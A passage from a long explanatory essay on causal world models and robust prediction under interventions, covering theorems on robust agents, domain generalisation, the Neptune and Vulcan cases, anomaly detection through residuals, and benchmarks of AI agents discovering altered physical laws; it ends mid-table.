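We can predict the effect of setting one variable in a causal model by deleting that variable's factor and keeping the rest. For planets, the variables are the masses and the positions and velocities at each moment. The law of gravity supplies the factors that link one moment to the next. Making a planet ten times heavier replaces the factor for its mass but does not change the law.

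This convenience depends on factoring the joint distribution in the causal direction. Suppose a catalogue lists the mass *M* of each star and the length *T* of its planet's year, but not the planet's distance. One can write the joint distribution as *P(M)P(T|M)* or as *P(T)P(M|T)*. If heavy stars become more common, only *P(M)* changes in the first version, but both factors change in the second, because the likely mass of a star whose planet has a one-year orbit depends on how common heavy stars are. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) found that a model with the correct causal direction adapts much faster when an intervention changes the cause. The force calculation had the same advantage over fitted ellipses when the hidden companion arrived, because it needed only one new number.

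A predictor can also rely on stable mechanisms without modelling the whole system, by using only the direct causes of the outcome. *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* (2019) explains that such a predictor remains valid under any intervention on its inputs. A predictor that diagnoses a disease from its symptoms can fail under intervention, because a treatment might suppress the symptoms. But the guarantee for causal predictors requires the inputs to include every direct cause, so it doesn't hold when an unrecorded planet affects the outcome.

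### The argument and its central theorem

Pearl says that robustness "requires a causal model of the environment". Applied to a new body, the argument has three premises:

1. The arrival of a new body or force is an intervention.
2. A predictor that stays accurate under interventions must contain a causal model.
3. Passive records alone cannot supply a causal model.

If all three are true, nobody can rely on a predictor fitted only to passive records once a new body arrives.

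Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a version of the second premise. Their theorem concerns an agent that makes a decision in order to obtain a high score, called its utility. A forecaster is such an agent if the decision is the forecast and the score is its accuracy. The agent's regret, *δ*, is the difference between the best possible expected score and its own. The theorem assumes that:

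- the list of variables is fixed and includes all common causes, and each variable has finitely many possible values;
- the decision does not affect the environment, as is true of eclipse forecasts;
- the best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment;
- the agent knows which change has occurred;
- the agent has low regret under every "local" intervention, which changes a variable without reference to the others, and under every random mixture of such interventions.

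If the regret is zero, the agent's decisions determine the causal network over everything that influences the score. If the regret is small, they determine an approximate network that may lack some weak links, with errors that grow in proportion to *δ*. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model can achieve low regret if it knows what has changed.

The proof recovers the network by questioning the agent. Suppose a forecaster has to say whether an eclipse will be on time or late, and scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Let *p* be the probability of a late eclipse when the Sun has a companion. To find *p* from the forecasts alone, announce a lottery. With probability *q*, someone puts a companion beside the Sun. Otherwise, someone forces the eclipse to be on time. The chance of a late eclipse is *qp*, so a perfect forecaster switches from "on time" to "late" when *qp* passes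 one half. If the switch comes at *q*\*, then

$$p=\frac{1}{2q^*}.$$

A switch at 0.625 means *p* is 0.8. If *p* is below one half, there is no switch, and the questioner instead uses a lottery that forces the eclipse to be late. A second round, with the companion absent, gives another probability. If the two probabilities differ, the companion affects the eclipse. The full proof works back in this way through all the causes of the score. A forecaster with a regret of up to 0.1 might switch anywhere between *qp* = 0.45 and *qp* = 0.55, so the estimate of *p* could range from 0.73 to 0.89.

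The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, meaning that an environment whose probabilities are drawn at random has zero probability of being an exception. Exactly deterministic laws also have zero probability under such a draw, so they could all be exceptions, and the theorem doesn't strictly guarantee anything about Newtonian orbits. However, the questioning method still works in the eclipse example if *p* is 1.

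The result does not depend on how the agent was built or trained, so no inductive bias can make an agent this robust without giving it the information in a causal model. But a post on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects to the term "world model" because it suggests a component that the agent consults, while the theorem shows only that an outsider could reconstruct the causal model from the agent's decisions. This objection is fair, and it is similar to the doubt about whether a force that researchers can read from a transformer affects its forecasts.

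The post also calls it unnatural to assume that the agent is told about each intervention and doesn't have to detect it. This assumption doesn't weaken the second premise. An agent that copes without being told could also cope when told, by ignoring the message, so it needs at least as much knowledge as an agent that is told. The assumption does matter for the converse, because a causal model is little help to a forecaster that doesn't know a companion has arrived.

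*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that must infer the change from their own history. If the correct forecast for the same sky depends on whether there is a hidden companion, a forecaster that does well in both cases must remember something different about the past in each. Suppose its expected loss in each case is at most a tenth of the penalty for a wrong forecast, the ambiguous sky always occurs, and later scores count as much as earlier ones. The distributions of its memory with and without the companion must then differ by at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

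### Agents with many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. A goal may have up to *n* steps, and for every goal the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible. The questioner offers such an agent a choice between two goals: that an action produces a certain result at most *k* times in a series of attempts, or that it does so more than *k* times. The value of *k* at which the choice changes reveals the probability *P* of the result, with an error of at most

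$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, this is 0.075 when *n* is 101 and 0.0075 when *n* is 10,001. If an agent pursues only immediate results, its choices provide no information about *P*. In experiments with 20 states and five actions, the recovered model was accurate on average even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

This theorem doesn't cover a new body, because it assumes that the environment's probabilities never change. Richens and Abel's team point out that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the old one. If two variables change together, an agent can plan without knowing which affects the other, but it needs to know this to predict what happens when someone alters one of them.

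Later work relaxed several assumptions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extended the 2024 theorem to agents whose actions affect their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the 2025 theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) required low regret only on average. In general, such performance determines the effects of interventions but not the answers to counterfactual questions. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent distinguishes situations its tasks never test. An agent whose tasks involve only light planets therefore need not encode the pull of heavy ones.

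### Whether a new body is an intervention

The first premise is questionable because Richens and Everitt count a change in starting conditions as an intervention, but not a change in the set of variables. If the causal model already includes a planet's mass and position, making the planet heavier or moving it is an intervention. But adding a planet that is not in the model adds new variables, so the theorem does not apply.

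One remedy is to list a tenth planet with zero mass in every training system. Adding a new body is then an intervention on that mass. But the theorem describes what a robust forecaster must know, not how to learn it, and training data in which the tenth mass is always zero contain no evidence of its effect. Whoever chooses the variables must also guess which properties will matter. Mass and position are not enough if the new body also has an electric charge. Drag presents the same problem. Because it depends on velocity, adding it isn't a local intervention, but it becomes one if the variables include gas density, set to zero until the gas arrives.

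A pairwise simulator doesn't need a fixed list of bodies, provided that a new body attracts others as the known ones do. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) treats added variables as a separate kind of shift and proves conditions under which a learner can identify them.

### What passive records can teach

Pearl writes that passive observation alone cannot reveal the effects of interventions, "regardless of how big the data". For example, in a record of only circular orbits around one star, each distance occurs with only one speed, so the record doesn't show what a slowed planet would do. But Pearl's methods combine passive data with causal assumptions, and some of those assumptions are easy to defend for orbits. Later positions cannot affect earlier ones, so the direction of cause is known. If the records include every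 body that matters, no hidden cause distorts the relation between position and acceleration.

Varied starting conditions then act as natural experiments. A comet whose orbit stretched from 0.055 to 1 AU from the Sun would move at 9.6 km/s at its farthest point, so its path would show how Earth would move if it were slowed to that speed. If we treat the orbits of Jupiter and Saturn as circles, the distance between the planets varies from 4.3 to 14.7 AU over about 20 years, so Jupiter's pull on Saturn varies more than elevenfold. Astronomers can therefore compare the effects of stronger and weaker pulls without moving either planet.

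The third premise is therefore too strong for astronomy. Passive records can be enough to learn the parts of a causal model that natural variation has tested. Vafa and colleagues simulated systems with random star masses, which amounted to an experiment on the star's pull, but nothing tested the pull of one planet on another.

### Accuracy under a limited set of changes

Few forecasters need low regret under every possible intervention. A network that has learned the Sun-only law from stars of many masses has the wrong causal model, but it can still forecast light planets correctly around a heavier star if it can infer the star's mass from its inputs. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer changes to have learned only part of the causal network.

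Some recent methods aim for this more modest robustness. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) requires a simplified causal model to agree with a detailed one across a limited set of relevant environments, which is more tractable than requiring agreement in all of them. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025) represents the plausible changes as a set of causal models, which users can narrow with background knowledge. Both methods can cover a change that a forecaster foresees, such as the Sun gaining a companion, but an unsuspected force will probably lie outside the chosen environments or models.

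### Methods that search for stable relations

If causal relations stay fixed when conditions change, a learner might find them by looking for relations that hold in several sets of records. Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen developed this idea in 2016 as invariant causal prediction, which looks for a set of inputs, *S*, for which *P(Y|S)* is the same in every training environment. For planets around different stars, *S* would have to include star mass as well as distance, because planets at the same distance from stars of different mass have different accelerations.

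A relation can hold across all the available records without being causal. On circular orbits the acceleration is also *v*²/*r* around every star, so the search could just as easily choose speed and distance. For the slowed Earth, that relation would give an acceleration more than nine times too small, while the one based on the star's mass would still be right. The training environments have to include changes that make the two relations give different accelerations.

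Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and three colleagues proposed in 2019, applies the same idea to neural networks. It trains a network to represent its inputs so that a single linear classifier on top is the best one in every training environment. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), by two of the four, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, compared nine methods by training 45,900 networks on seven collections of images, each time hiding one environment, such as cartoons, for the test. Plain training minimised the average error on the remaining environments. The table gives the percentage of test images that networks trained with plain training and with IRM classified correctly, depending on which data the researchers used to choose the training settings.

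| Data used to choose settings | All collections: plain | All collections: IRM | Coloured digits: plain | Coloured digits: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 67.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training environment left out in turn | 63.8 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Images from the test environment | 68.9 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No method beat plain training by more than one percentage point on average. IRM had a large advantage only on the coloured digits, and only when the researchers tuned it on the test environment, which a forecaster cannot do before a new body arrives.

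The comparison provides less evidence about mechanism change than the number of networks suggests, because in six of the seven collections the environments differ in the kind of image but probably not in the correct label for a given image. Only the coloured digits change the relation between image and label. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz add that every method assumes some stable relation that nobody can test in advance, and they compare this to relying on Newton's law of gravitation, which has resisted refutation but nobody can prove.

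Later researchers asked why plain training was so hard to beat. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, attributed the differences between methods mostly to a trade-off between training error and the complexity of the predictor. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggested that the extra penalties raise the training error enough to cancel their benefit. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) described IRM as generalising poorly both in theory and in experiments. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) found most methods no better than plain training on WILDS, another benchmark of shifted data, but reported that its own causal design improved on plain training for almost every dataset.

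Using only causal inputs can also discard useful information. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) compares a model that used only the direct causes of patients' outcomes with one that used every variable. In theory the first has the best worst-case performance, but the second did better in the tests. Similarly, a forecaster who used only direct causes might discard a neighbouring planet's wobble, even if it was the only sign of a hidden body.

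Interventions in the training data now look more useful than a special training objective. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) reports that such interventions helped networks predict scenes with more agents. A network given the causal graph did no better in unfamiliar conditions than one without it when both could observe everything and had equal training data. With only partial observation, the graph limited the growth of errors. The tests with more agents did not include networks that received laser-scanner readings, and the study concludes that learning robust causal representations from such raw signals is practically intractable when interventions are limited.

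## How an unknown body or force is noticed and identified

A forecaster whose records contain no trace of a new body can't foresee its effects, but can notice them afterwards, because the forecasts start to miss. The evidence is in the residuals, the differences between what observers record and what the predictor gave:

$$e_t = y_t - f(x_t).$$

If nothing has changed, the residuals scatter around zero and are about as large as they were on held-out data. A new pull shifts them to one side, but at first the shift can be too small to see in any single observation. Suppose a telescope's readings scatter by 2 arcseconds, and an unknown body has moved a planet 0.5 arcseconds ahead of its predicted place. The average of *n* readings scatters by only 2/√*n* arcseconds. With 100 readings the scatter is 0.2 arcseconds and the shift is two and a half times as large, which is suggestive. With 400 readings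 the scatter is 0.1 arcseconds and the shift is five times as large, so chance is no longer a serious explanation. In practice the shift usually grows over time, and how it grows is a clue to its cause.

Refitting a predictor to new observations can hide the effect of an unknown body. If a forecaster refits a planet's orbit to the latest observations every year, the six numbers that describe the orbit change to account for part of that effect, and the residuals stay small for a while. Checking for an unknown body therefore requires observations that were not used in the fit.

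### Uranus and Neptune

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. Earlier astronomers had recorded it several times as a star, so Alexis Bouvard had observations from well before the discovery when he calculated tables of its motion. He could not find an orbit that fitted both the old and the new observations, even allowing for the pulls of Jupiter and Saturn, and he dropped the old ones as unreliable. The tables he published in 1821 matched recent observations, but Uranus soon strayed from the positions they predicted. By the early 1840s the error was more than an arcminute, about a thirtieth of the Moon's apparent width.

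The observations might have been bad, gravity might have worked differently so far from the Sun, or an unknown planet might have been pulling on Uranus. John Couch Adams in Cambridge and Urbain Le Verrier in Paris each took up the third idea, without knowing of the other's work. Adams proceeded roughly as follows:

1. Assume a distance for the unknown planet, using Bode's law, a rule of thumb that roughly matched the spacing of the known planets.
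2. Calculate the path of Uranus with such a planet present.
3. Subtract this path from the recorded one.
4. Adjust the unknown planet's mass and orbit to shrink the difference, and repeat.

The timing of the residuals is most useful for finding the unknown body's direction. Uranus goes round the Sun in 84 years and Neptune in 165, so Uranus overtakes Neptune about every 171 years, and it did so around 1822. Neptune pulled Uranus forwards until then, and held it back once Uranus had passed. At its closest, Neptune pulls on Uranus about 1/6,000 as hard as the Sun does, and some twenty times as hard as when the two planets are on opposite sides of the Sun. The disturbance was therefore strongest around 1822, so the unknown planet had to lie roughly in the direction of Uranus at that time.

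Neptune's distance and mass were much harder to determine. A planet twice as far from Uranus with four times the mass exerts the same pull at closest approach. Le Verrier's predicted orbit had an average distance of about 36 AU from the Sun, whereas Neptune's is 30, but he also made the planet about twice as heavy as it is, so the two errors partly cancelled. Critics later argued that he and Adams were also lucky in their timing, because their predicted orbits happened to give nearly the right direction around the time of the search. Adams's successive solutions differed enough to send James Challis, who was searching from Cambridge, to the wrong part of the sky.

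Johann Galle in Berlin received Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune's position on 23 September 1846 and looked for the planet that night. His assistant Heinrich d'Arrest checked each star against a newly printed chart, and in less than an hour they found one that wasn't on it, within a degree of the predicted place. Several people had seen Neptune before but had no reason to suspect that particular star. Galileo drew it in 1612 and 1613, and observers in Paris recorded it in 1795. Challis had seen it twice that August, but he lacked an up-to-date chart and didn't recognise it.

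### Mercury and Vulcan

Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun, advances by about 575 arcseconds a century relative to the stars. The pulls of the other planets account for about 532 of these. Le Verrier announced the excess in 1859, putting it at 38 arcseconds, which later work raised to 43. He again proposed unseen matter, either a planet inside Mercury's orbit or a group of smaller bodies. An amateur astronomer, Edmond Lescarbault, reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun that year, and the supposed planet became known as Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, mostly during eclipses, but never confirmed a sighting. At 0.1 AU from the Sun, Vulcan would need roughly half the Earth's mass, several times Mercury's, to cause the excess, so it should not have been hard to find.

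Others changed the law of gravity instead. In 1894 Asaph Hall proposed that gravity falls off slightly faster than the square of the distance. If the force is proportional to 1/*r*<sup>2+*δ*</sup>, the perihelion of a nearly circular orbit advances by π*δ* radians per revolution. Mercury makes 415 revolutions a century, so an extra advance of 43 arcseconds a century requires a *δ* of 0.00000016. But the law has to hold for every orbit, including the Moon's. The Moon makes 1,337 revolutions a century, so the same *δ* would add nearly 140 arcseconds a century to the motion of its perigee. Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion soon ruled that out.

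Albert Einstein's general relativity, completed in 1915, gives an advance per revolution of

$$\Delta\varphi=\frac{6\pi GM}{c^2 a(1-e^2)},$$

where *c* is the speed of light, *a* the semi-major axis and *e* the eccentricity. On a nearly circular orbit this is 3(*v*/*c*)² of a full turn, so it depends only on the planet's speed, which its distance from the Sun determines. For Mercury the formula gives 43 arcseconds a century, and Einstein had no number to adjust to make it fit.

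The table takes three explanations that all match Mercury and works out what each implies for its neighbours, in arcseconds per century.

| Explanation | Mercury | Venus | Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet very close to the Sun | 43 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Gravity with exponent 2.00000016 | 43 | 17 | 10 |
| General relativity | 43 | 8.6 | 3.8 |

The motion of Mercury's perihelion alone cannot distinguish an unknown body from an unknown force, but comparing it with that of a second planet can. Venus's orbit is so nearly circular that its perihelion is hard to locate, and nineteenth-century observations were not good enough to decide between the two explanations. Modern observations agree with general relativity.

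Le Verrier inferred an unknown planet from the residuals in Uranus's orbit and again from those in Mercury's, and he could not have told from his method that only the first inference was right. The residuals caused by an unknown body change as other planets pass it and are largest for its neighbours, so astronomers can use them to work out which patch of sky to search. If the law is wrong instead, the errors follow one formula for every body, in this case a formula in distance and speed. However, the steady advance of Mercury's perihelion fitted both explanations, because the pull of a planet circling close to the Sun also averages out to a steady advance. To tell which explanation was right, astronomers had to look for the planet, fail to find it, and compare the rival laws on other orbits.

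### Why a trained network gives no warning

A network trained to minimise squared error outputs a prediction without an uncertainty. Its designer can have it output an uncertainty too, but the network learns that uncertainty from its errors on the training data. If those errors were about 1 km, it will still report an uncertainty of about 1 km when an unrecorded body has thrown its forecast off by 42 km.

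Classifiers can even become more certain as they go wrong. A network that predicts whether an eclipse will happen typically computes a score *s* and turns it into a probability, 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*s*</sup>). Since the outputs of many networks continue in straight lines outside the training data, the score can keep growing there. A score of 2 at the edge of the data means a probability of 88 per cent. If the score has risen to 10 further out, the probability is 99.995 per cent, although the network has no more evidence than before. (Image classifiers that drift towards an average answer behave better in this respect.)

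A popular remedy is an ensemble, a set of networks trained from different random seeds. If they disagree about an input, the forecaster should distrust them all. For *K* networks with average forecast *f̄*, simple algebra gives

$$\frac1K\sum_k (f_k-y)^2=(\bar f-y)^2+\frac1K\sum_k (f_k-\bar f)^2 .$$

The left side is their average squared error. The forecaster can calculate only the last term, the disagreement, before knowing the outcome *y*. Any error the networks share is in the other term. Suppose three networks, trained as in the earlier example of the Sun's pull, continue beyond 2 AU in straight lines with slopes of −0.225, −0.25 and −0.275. At 4 AU they predict −0.20, −0.25 and −0.30, whereas the true value is 0.0625. Their disagreement is large enough to warn the forecaster, but it makes up less than 2 per cent of the average squared error.

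Out-of-distribution detectors build on the earlier check of how far an input lies from the training data. They use either the raw measurements or the network's activations and, like that check, miss an unrecorded body that has just arrived.

Conformal prediction, a third approach, uses past errors to put a margin around each forecast. With 99 held-out errors, a margin equal to the 90th smallest will contain at least 90 per cent of new outcomes on average, whatever the predictor. This guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as the old ones, so it no longer holds when a new body arrives. The failure is easy to see afterwards from a run of misses. If misses were independent and no more frequent than one in ten, the probability of ten in a row would be at most one in ten billion.

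The table applies three of these checks to the newcomers from the earlier planetary example.

| Newcomer | Input detector | Ensemble disagreement | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet at 30 AU | Catches it | Usually catches it | Catch it if the forecasts are wrong |
| Recorded tenth planet | Catches it if the number of bodies is an input | Misses it if every network ignores the extra input | Catch it if the pull is strong enough |
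| Unrecorded body | Misses it at first | Misses it at first | Catch it once the error exceeds the noise |
| Drag | Misses it until orbits have shrunk | Misses it until orbits have shrunk | Catch it once the error exceeds the noise |

A careful forecaster uses the first two checks before the forecast fails and the residuals afterwards. Early on, only the residuals are much use for an unrecorded body or force.

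### Satellites, burns and storms

Satellite operators forecast orbits days ahead to avoid collisions, but unexpected forces regularly make the forecasts wrong. Another operator may fire a satellite's thrusters without announcing it, or a solar storm may heat the upper atmosphere, which expands and increases the drag on everything in low orbit. SpaceX reported that a storm in February 2022 raised drag by up to 50 per cent compared with its earlier launches, and the company lost about 40 of the 49 Starlink satellites it had just launched.

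Slowing a satellite drops it to a lower, faster orbit, so it moves ahead of its forecast position. If a short burn slows it by Δ*v*, it is ahead by about 3Δ*v* *t* after a time *t*. If extra drag causes a constant deceleration *a*, it is ahead by about 1.5*at*². After one day, a burn of 4 centimetres per second puts the satellite about 10 km ahead. A storm that adds a millionth of a metre per second per second of drag, about half of a typical satellite's ordinary drag at an altitude of 400 km, puts it about 11 km ahead over the same period.

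| Time since the change | Ahead after the burn | Ahead under extra drag |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 2.6 km | 0.7 km |
| 1 day | 10 km | 11 km |
| 2 days | 21 km | 45 km |
| 3 days | 31 km | 101 km |

A single position taken after one day cannot distinguish a burn from a storm, but two or three positions on different days can. Checking other satellites is quicker, because a burn affects only one satellite, while a storm affects all those at low altitude, especially light ones with large solar panels. Neptune and Mercury show the same contrast over a longer period. A forecaster who mistakes a burn for drag will raise the drag in the model and predict that the satellite will keep speeding up, when it is actually coasting on a slightly lower orbit. A forecaster who refits the drag during a storm will make a similar error once the storm is over.

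Engineers can keep the physics-based calculation and train a network on its residuals to correct recurring errors, such as those from a poorly known drag coefficient. The network can also partly correct for storms if its inputs include measurements of solar and magnetic activity. A very strong storm will then produce inputs outside the training range, which an input detector can flag. Without those measurements, the storm is a hidden variable. An unannounced burn is always a hidden variable, because it depends on somebody's decision, which no record of past positions contains.

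### Adapting from a few examples

Once the residuals show that something has changed, the forecaster needs a new predictor, often with few observations to build it from. One option is to retrain the network, which can erase some of what it learned before. Another is to keep its weights fixed and supply the recent observations as an extra input, which researchers call in-context adaptation. This works only if the network learned to use such observations during training.

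*Scaling to Adapt* (Yan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a network predicts what happens in small simulated worlds, with and without examples from them. In one of these worlds, an agent moves about a 17 × 17 grid on the commands up, down, left, right and wait, and a hidden rule changes what the commands do. Each example consists of an image of the grid, a command and the image that followed. The researchers trained the network on worlds with one hidden rule each, then tested it on worlds with two, in pairs it had never seen. It predicted the next state correctly 31.6 per cent of the time without examples, and 69.3 per cent of the time with 256 examples from the new world.

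In a separate set of runs they altered the examples to find out what the network was using.

| Examples supplied | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 31.8% |
| Right rules, same layout | 69.1% |
| Right rules, different layout | 69.1% |
| Right rules, commands reassigned among the examples | 40.2% |
| Right rules, one example repeated | 36.8% |
| Wrong rules, same layout | 22.0% |

The layout made no difference, so the network was using the effects of the commands rather than the appearance of the scene. It did worse with examples from a world with the wrong rules than with no examples. Continuing to give a network the complete record after a new force appears could therefore harm its predictions, because the older part of the record follows the old rules. The forecaster has to decide when the change began, and the residuals are the natural evidence for that.

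Pairs of familiar rules are an easier test than an unfamiliar rule. In one test of an unfamiliar rule, a gate that was absent from training blocked sideways movement. The examples again raised overall accuracy, but they lowered accuracy on the moves that the gate should have stopped, where the network often predicted that the agent would pass straight through. More training did not reliably help either. In the grid world, the largest training runs reduced the error on familiar rules but increased one measure of error on unseen pairs, although the examples still helped.

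The examples also came from random commands, so they included the results of many small interventions. An astronomer has to wait for the planets' natural motion to produce such examples. In the tests that follow, an AI agent (a language model that can run experiments and write code) has at least some choice of what to observe.

### AI agents that look for an altered law

*Gravity-Bench-v1* (Koblischke, Jang and colleagues, 2025) came closest to the astronomers' situation. An agent chose when to observe two simulated stars orbiting each other, up to 100 times, then answered a question about them. Six of the scenarios departed from real physics. Three added drag, and three changed the exponent of gravity from 2 to 2 + *α*, as Hall had done for Mercury, but by far more (*α* was 0.03 in one example). The best agent, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, answered 49.4 per cent of all the questions correctly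 with the limited observations and 73.9 per cent with the complete record. It repeatedly found the altered exponent when it had the complete record, but did not do so consistently with 100 observations.

The limit of 100 observations made that question hard. The researchers' own method had an error above 1,000 per cent with 100 evenly spaced observations, but only 1.7 per cent with 70 carefully chosen ones. On average, o4-mini-high used only 33 of its 100 observations, and the other models used fewer. The models also took shortcuts. The project's website, GravityBench, gives the example of assuming that a star has a mass of 1 kg instead of working it out.

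*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can identify a hidden physical law by experiment. In a task about gravity, the agent sets the masses and the distance, which an astronomer cannot do, and receives a measurement of either the force itself or the behaviour of a larger system that depends on it. Each hidden law is a textbook law with its exponents or operations changed, and there are 324 tasks across 12 areas of physics. An answer counts as correct if the formula has the right form, whatever its constants. GPT-5 scored highest, with 75.9 per cent overall and 40.3 per cent on the hardest laws in the most complex systems. On those, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 16.7 per cent and every other model scored below 6 per cent.

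Two of the findings matter for residuals. Very slight random noise in the measurements reduced GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 12 to 16 per cent, and real observations are much noisier. Letting the agents run code helped weak models but slightly hurt most of the strong ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest that strong models used code to tune the formula they already had and stopped considering others, though they call this evidence correlational. An astronomer makes a similar mistake by repeatedly refitting an orbit instead of considering an unknown body.

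In both tests the agent knows what kind of quantity to look for, but hidden bodies are harder to identify. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in 22 simulated worlds with strange laws, and some of these worlds contain particles the agent cannot see. The agent releases test particles, receives their noisy tracks, and submits both a program that predicts motion and an explanation in words. To pass, it needs a prediction error below 10 per cent of the natural variation and an explanation score of at least 0.9 out of 1. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4 per cent of the worlds on a single attempt, and half of the worlds at least once in five attempts. The failures were concentrated in worlds with hidden structure, such as invisible matter or an extra dimension. GPT-5.5 predicted motion more accurately but passed fewer worlds, apparently because it settled on a law early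 and then adjusted the numbers in it. *EurekaBench* (2026) found a similar gap between prediction and insight in six other fields.

Having many bodies made noise less of a problem. In a world with only two particles, the quality of the explanations collapsed once noise exceeded 20 per cent. In a world with 26 particles, called "ether", Claude Opus 4.7 still explained the law well at 50 per cent noise. *EvoSCM* (2026) describes ether as combining a central force with a push in one fixed direction. The push acts on particles throughout that world, so each track provides further evidence of it. The agent also noticed the noise and designed experiments to reduce its effect.

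Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) report more recent scores on these two tests in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*. They tested three fairly small models with EpiCompass, a system that keeps a list of the agent's hypotheses with the evidence for and against each one. With it, Muse-Glimmer-30B rose from 66.5 to 72.1 per cent on NewtonBench, and Gemini 3.7 Flash from 37.7 to 53.0. On DiscoverPhysics, Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 15.2 per cent of worlds on one attempt and 36.4 per cent in three. These scores are below the best earlier ones, but they come from small models and are weak evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 could do.

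In the same study, about a quarter of a plain agent's failures came from keeping a hypothesis after recognising that the evidence contradicted it. EpiCompass reduced such errors on NewtonBench from 15.7 to 9.5 per cent of all runs.

All of these tests tell the agent that there is a law to find, a hint Bouvard did not have about the planet. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed this hint. The study put 12 models in simulated rooms with balls and boxes, gave each up to 100 turns, and asked them only to explore freely. One room had ordinary physics, and each of the other 14 had a single altered law. In one, for instance, two balls rose whenever they came close together. A discovery counted only if the report described the law completely and the agent's own experiments supported it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 16.7 per cent of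 its runs, and the other 11 models succeeded in none.

Partial successes were common under this strict standard. Nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's reports were well supported, but most described the law incompletely. One report established that certain red balls attract each other, but not how the attraction depends on distance. Claude Opus 5 identified the law correctly in 16.7 per cent of its runs, but never with adequate evidence. When GPT-6 Astra was told that laws might be altered and was given a clue, its success rate rose to 28.6 per cent and it needed fewer turns. Raising the limit to 500 turns did not help, because the model stopped after about 40 either way.

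In one room, two models observed a residual, but only one acted on it. A force pushed a red ball steadily north, but pushing or throwing any object switched the force off for a while. GPT-6 Astra saw the red ball start moving when nothing had touched it, postponed its planned experiment, measured the delay before the force returned and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but carried on with its plan.

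Models can also make the opposite error and report an anomaly where there is none. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) describes a task on how gold absorbs neutrons. Qwen3.7-Max found the best-fitting formula of any model by adding a second peak that the data did not contain. In the room with ordinary physics, Yang and colleagues' judge rejected 36.1 per cent of the reports, either for claiming an altered law or for explaining ordinary behaviour without enough evidence. One model concluded that a grey floor tile had less friction because a ball rolled further there after the same push, but the ball had already been moving before each push.

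## Prediction, explanation and understanding

In the DiscoverPhysics tests, agents had to predict motion and explain a hidden law. Marking the explanation separately makes sense only if it contains something that accurate predictions lack. Philosophers have argued about what that might be since the 1940s, often using eclipses, tides and planets as examples. The best-known early answer was that explanation and prediction hardly differ.

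### Explanation as deduction

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, treated an explanation as a deduction. Its premises are particular conditions *C* and general laws *L*, and its conclusion *E* describes the event:

$$C_1,\dots,C_k,\;L_1,\dots,L_r\;\Rightarrow\;E .$$

When someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the column dips before it rises. An explanation deduces this dip from conditions and laws. The conditions are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury and that it is in hot water. The laws are that glass and mercury expand when heated, mercury much more than glass, and that glass conducts heat poorly. The tube therefore widens before the mercury warms up, so the column must dip first. An explanation is sound only if its conclusion follows logically from its premises, the deduction needs at least one law, and the premises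 are testable and true.

A prediction has the same form as an explanation, and in their view the only difference is whether someone makes the deduction before or after learning that the event occurred. For an eclipse, the conditions are the positions and velocities of the Sun, Earth and Moon on some date, and the laws are Newton's. The calculation that explains the eclipse of August 1999 today would have predicted it in 1990. An explanation that could not have served as a prediction is incomplete. For instance, a burst tyre is an incomplete explanation of why a car overturned, because the burst alone would not have been enough to predict the accident.

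Laws can be explained too. Hempel and Oppenheim's example is Galileo's law of falling bodies, which follows from Newton's laws and the Earth's mass and radius. Chalub's derivation of the Saros from gravity is the same kind of explanation.

### Barometers, shadows and tides

Salmon (1989) explains in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* that the claim that explanation and prediction share one form has two parts. One is that every explanation could have served as a prediction. This is almost trivially true of deductions but fails for explanations that rest on statistics. Only about a quarter of people with untreated latent syphilis develop paresis, a late form of the disease. A doctor should therefore predict that a given patient will not develop it, even though syphilis explains the paresis when it occurs.

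The other half, that every prediction could serve as an explanation, has much worse problems. Hempel himself still called it an open question in 1965. The table adapts five of the standard counterexamples.

| What someone deduces | From what | Why it is no explanation |
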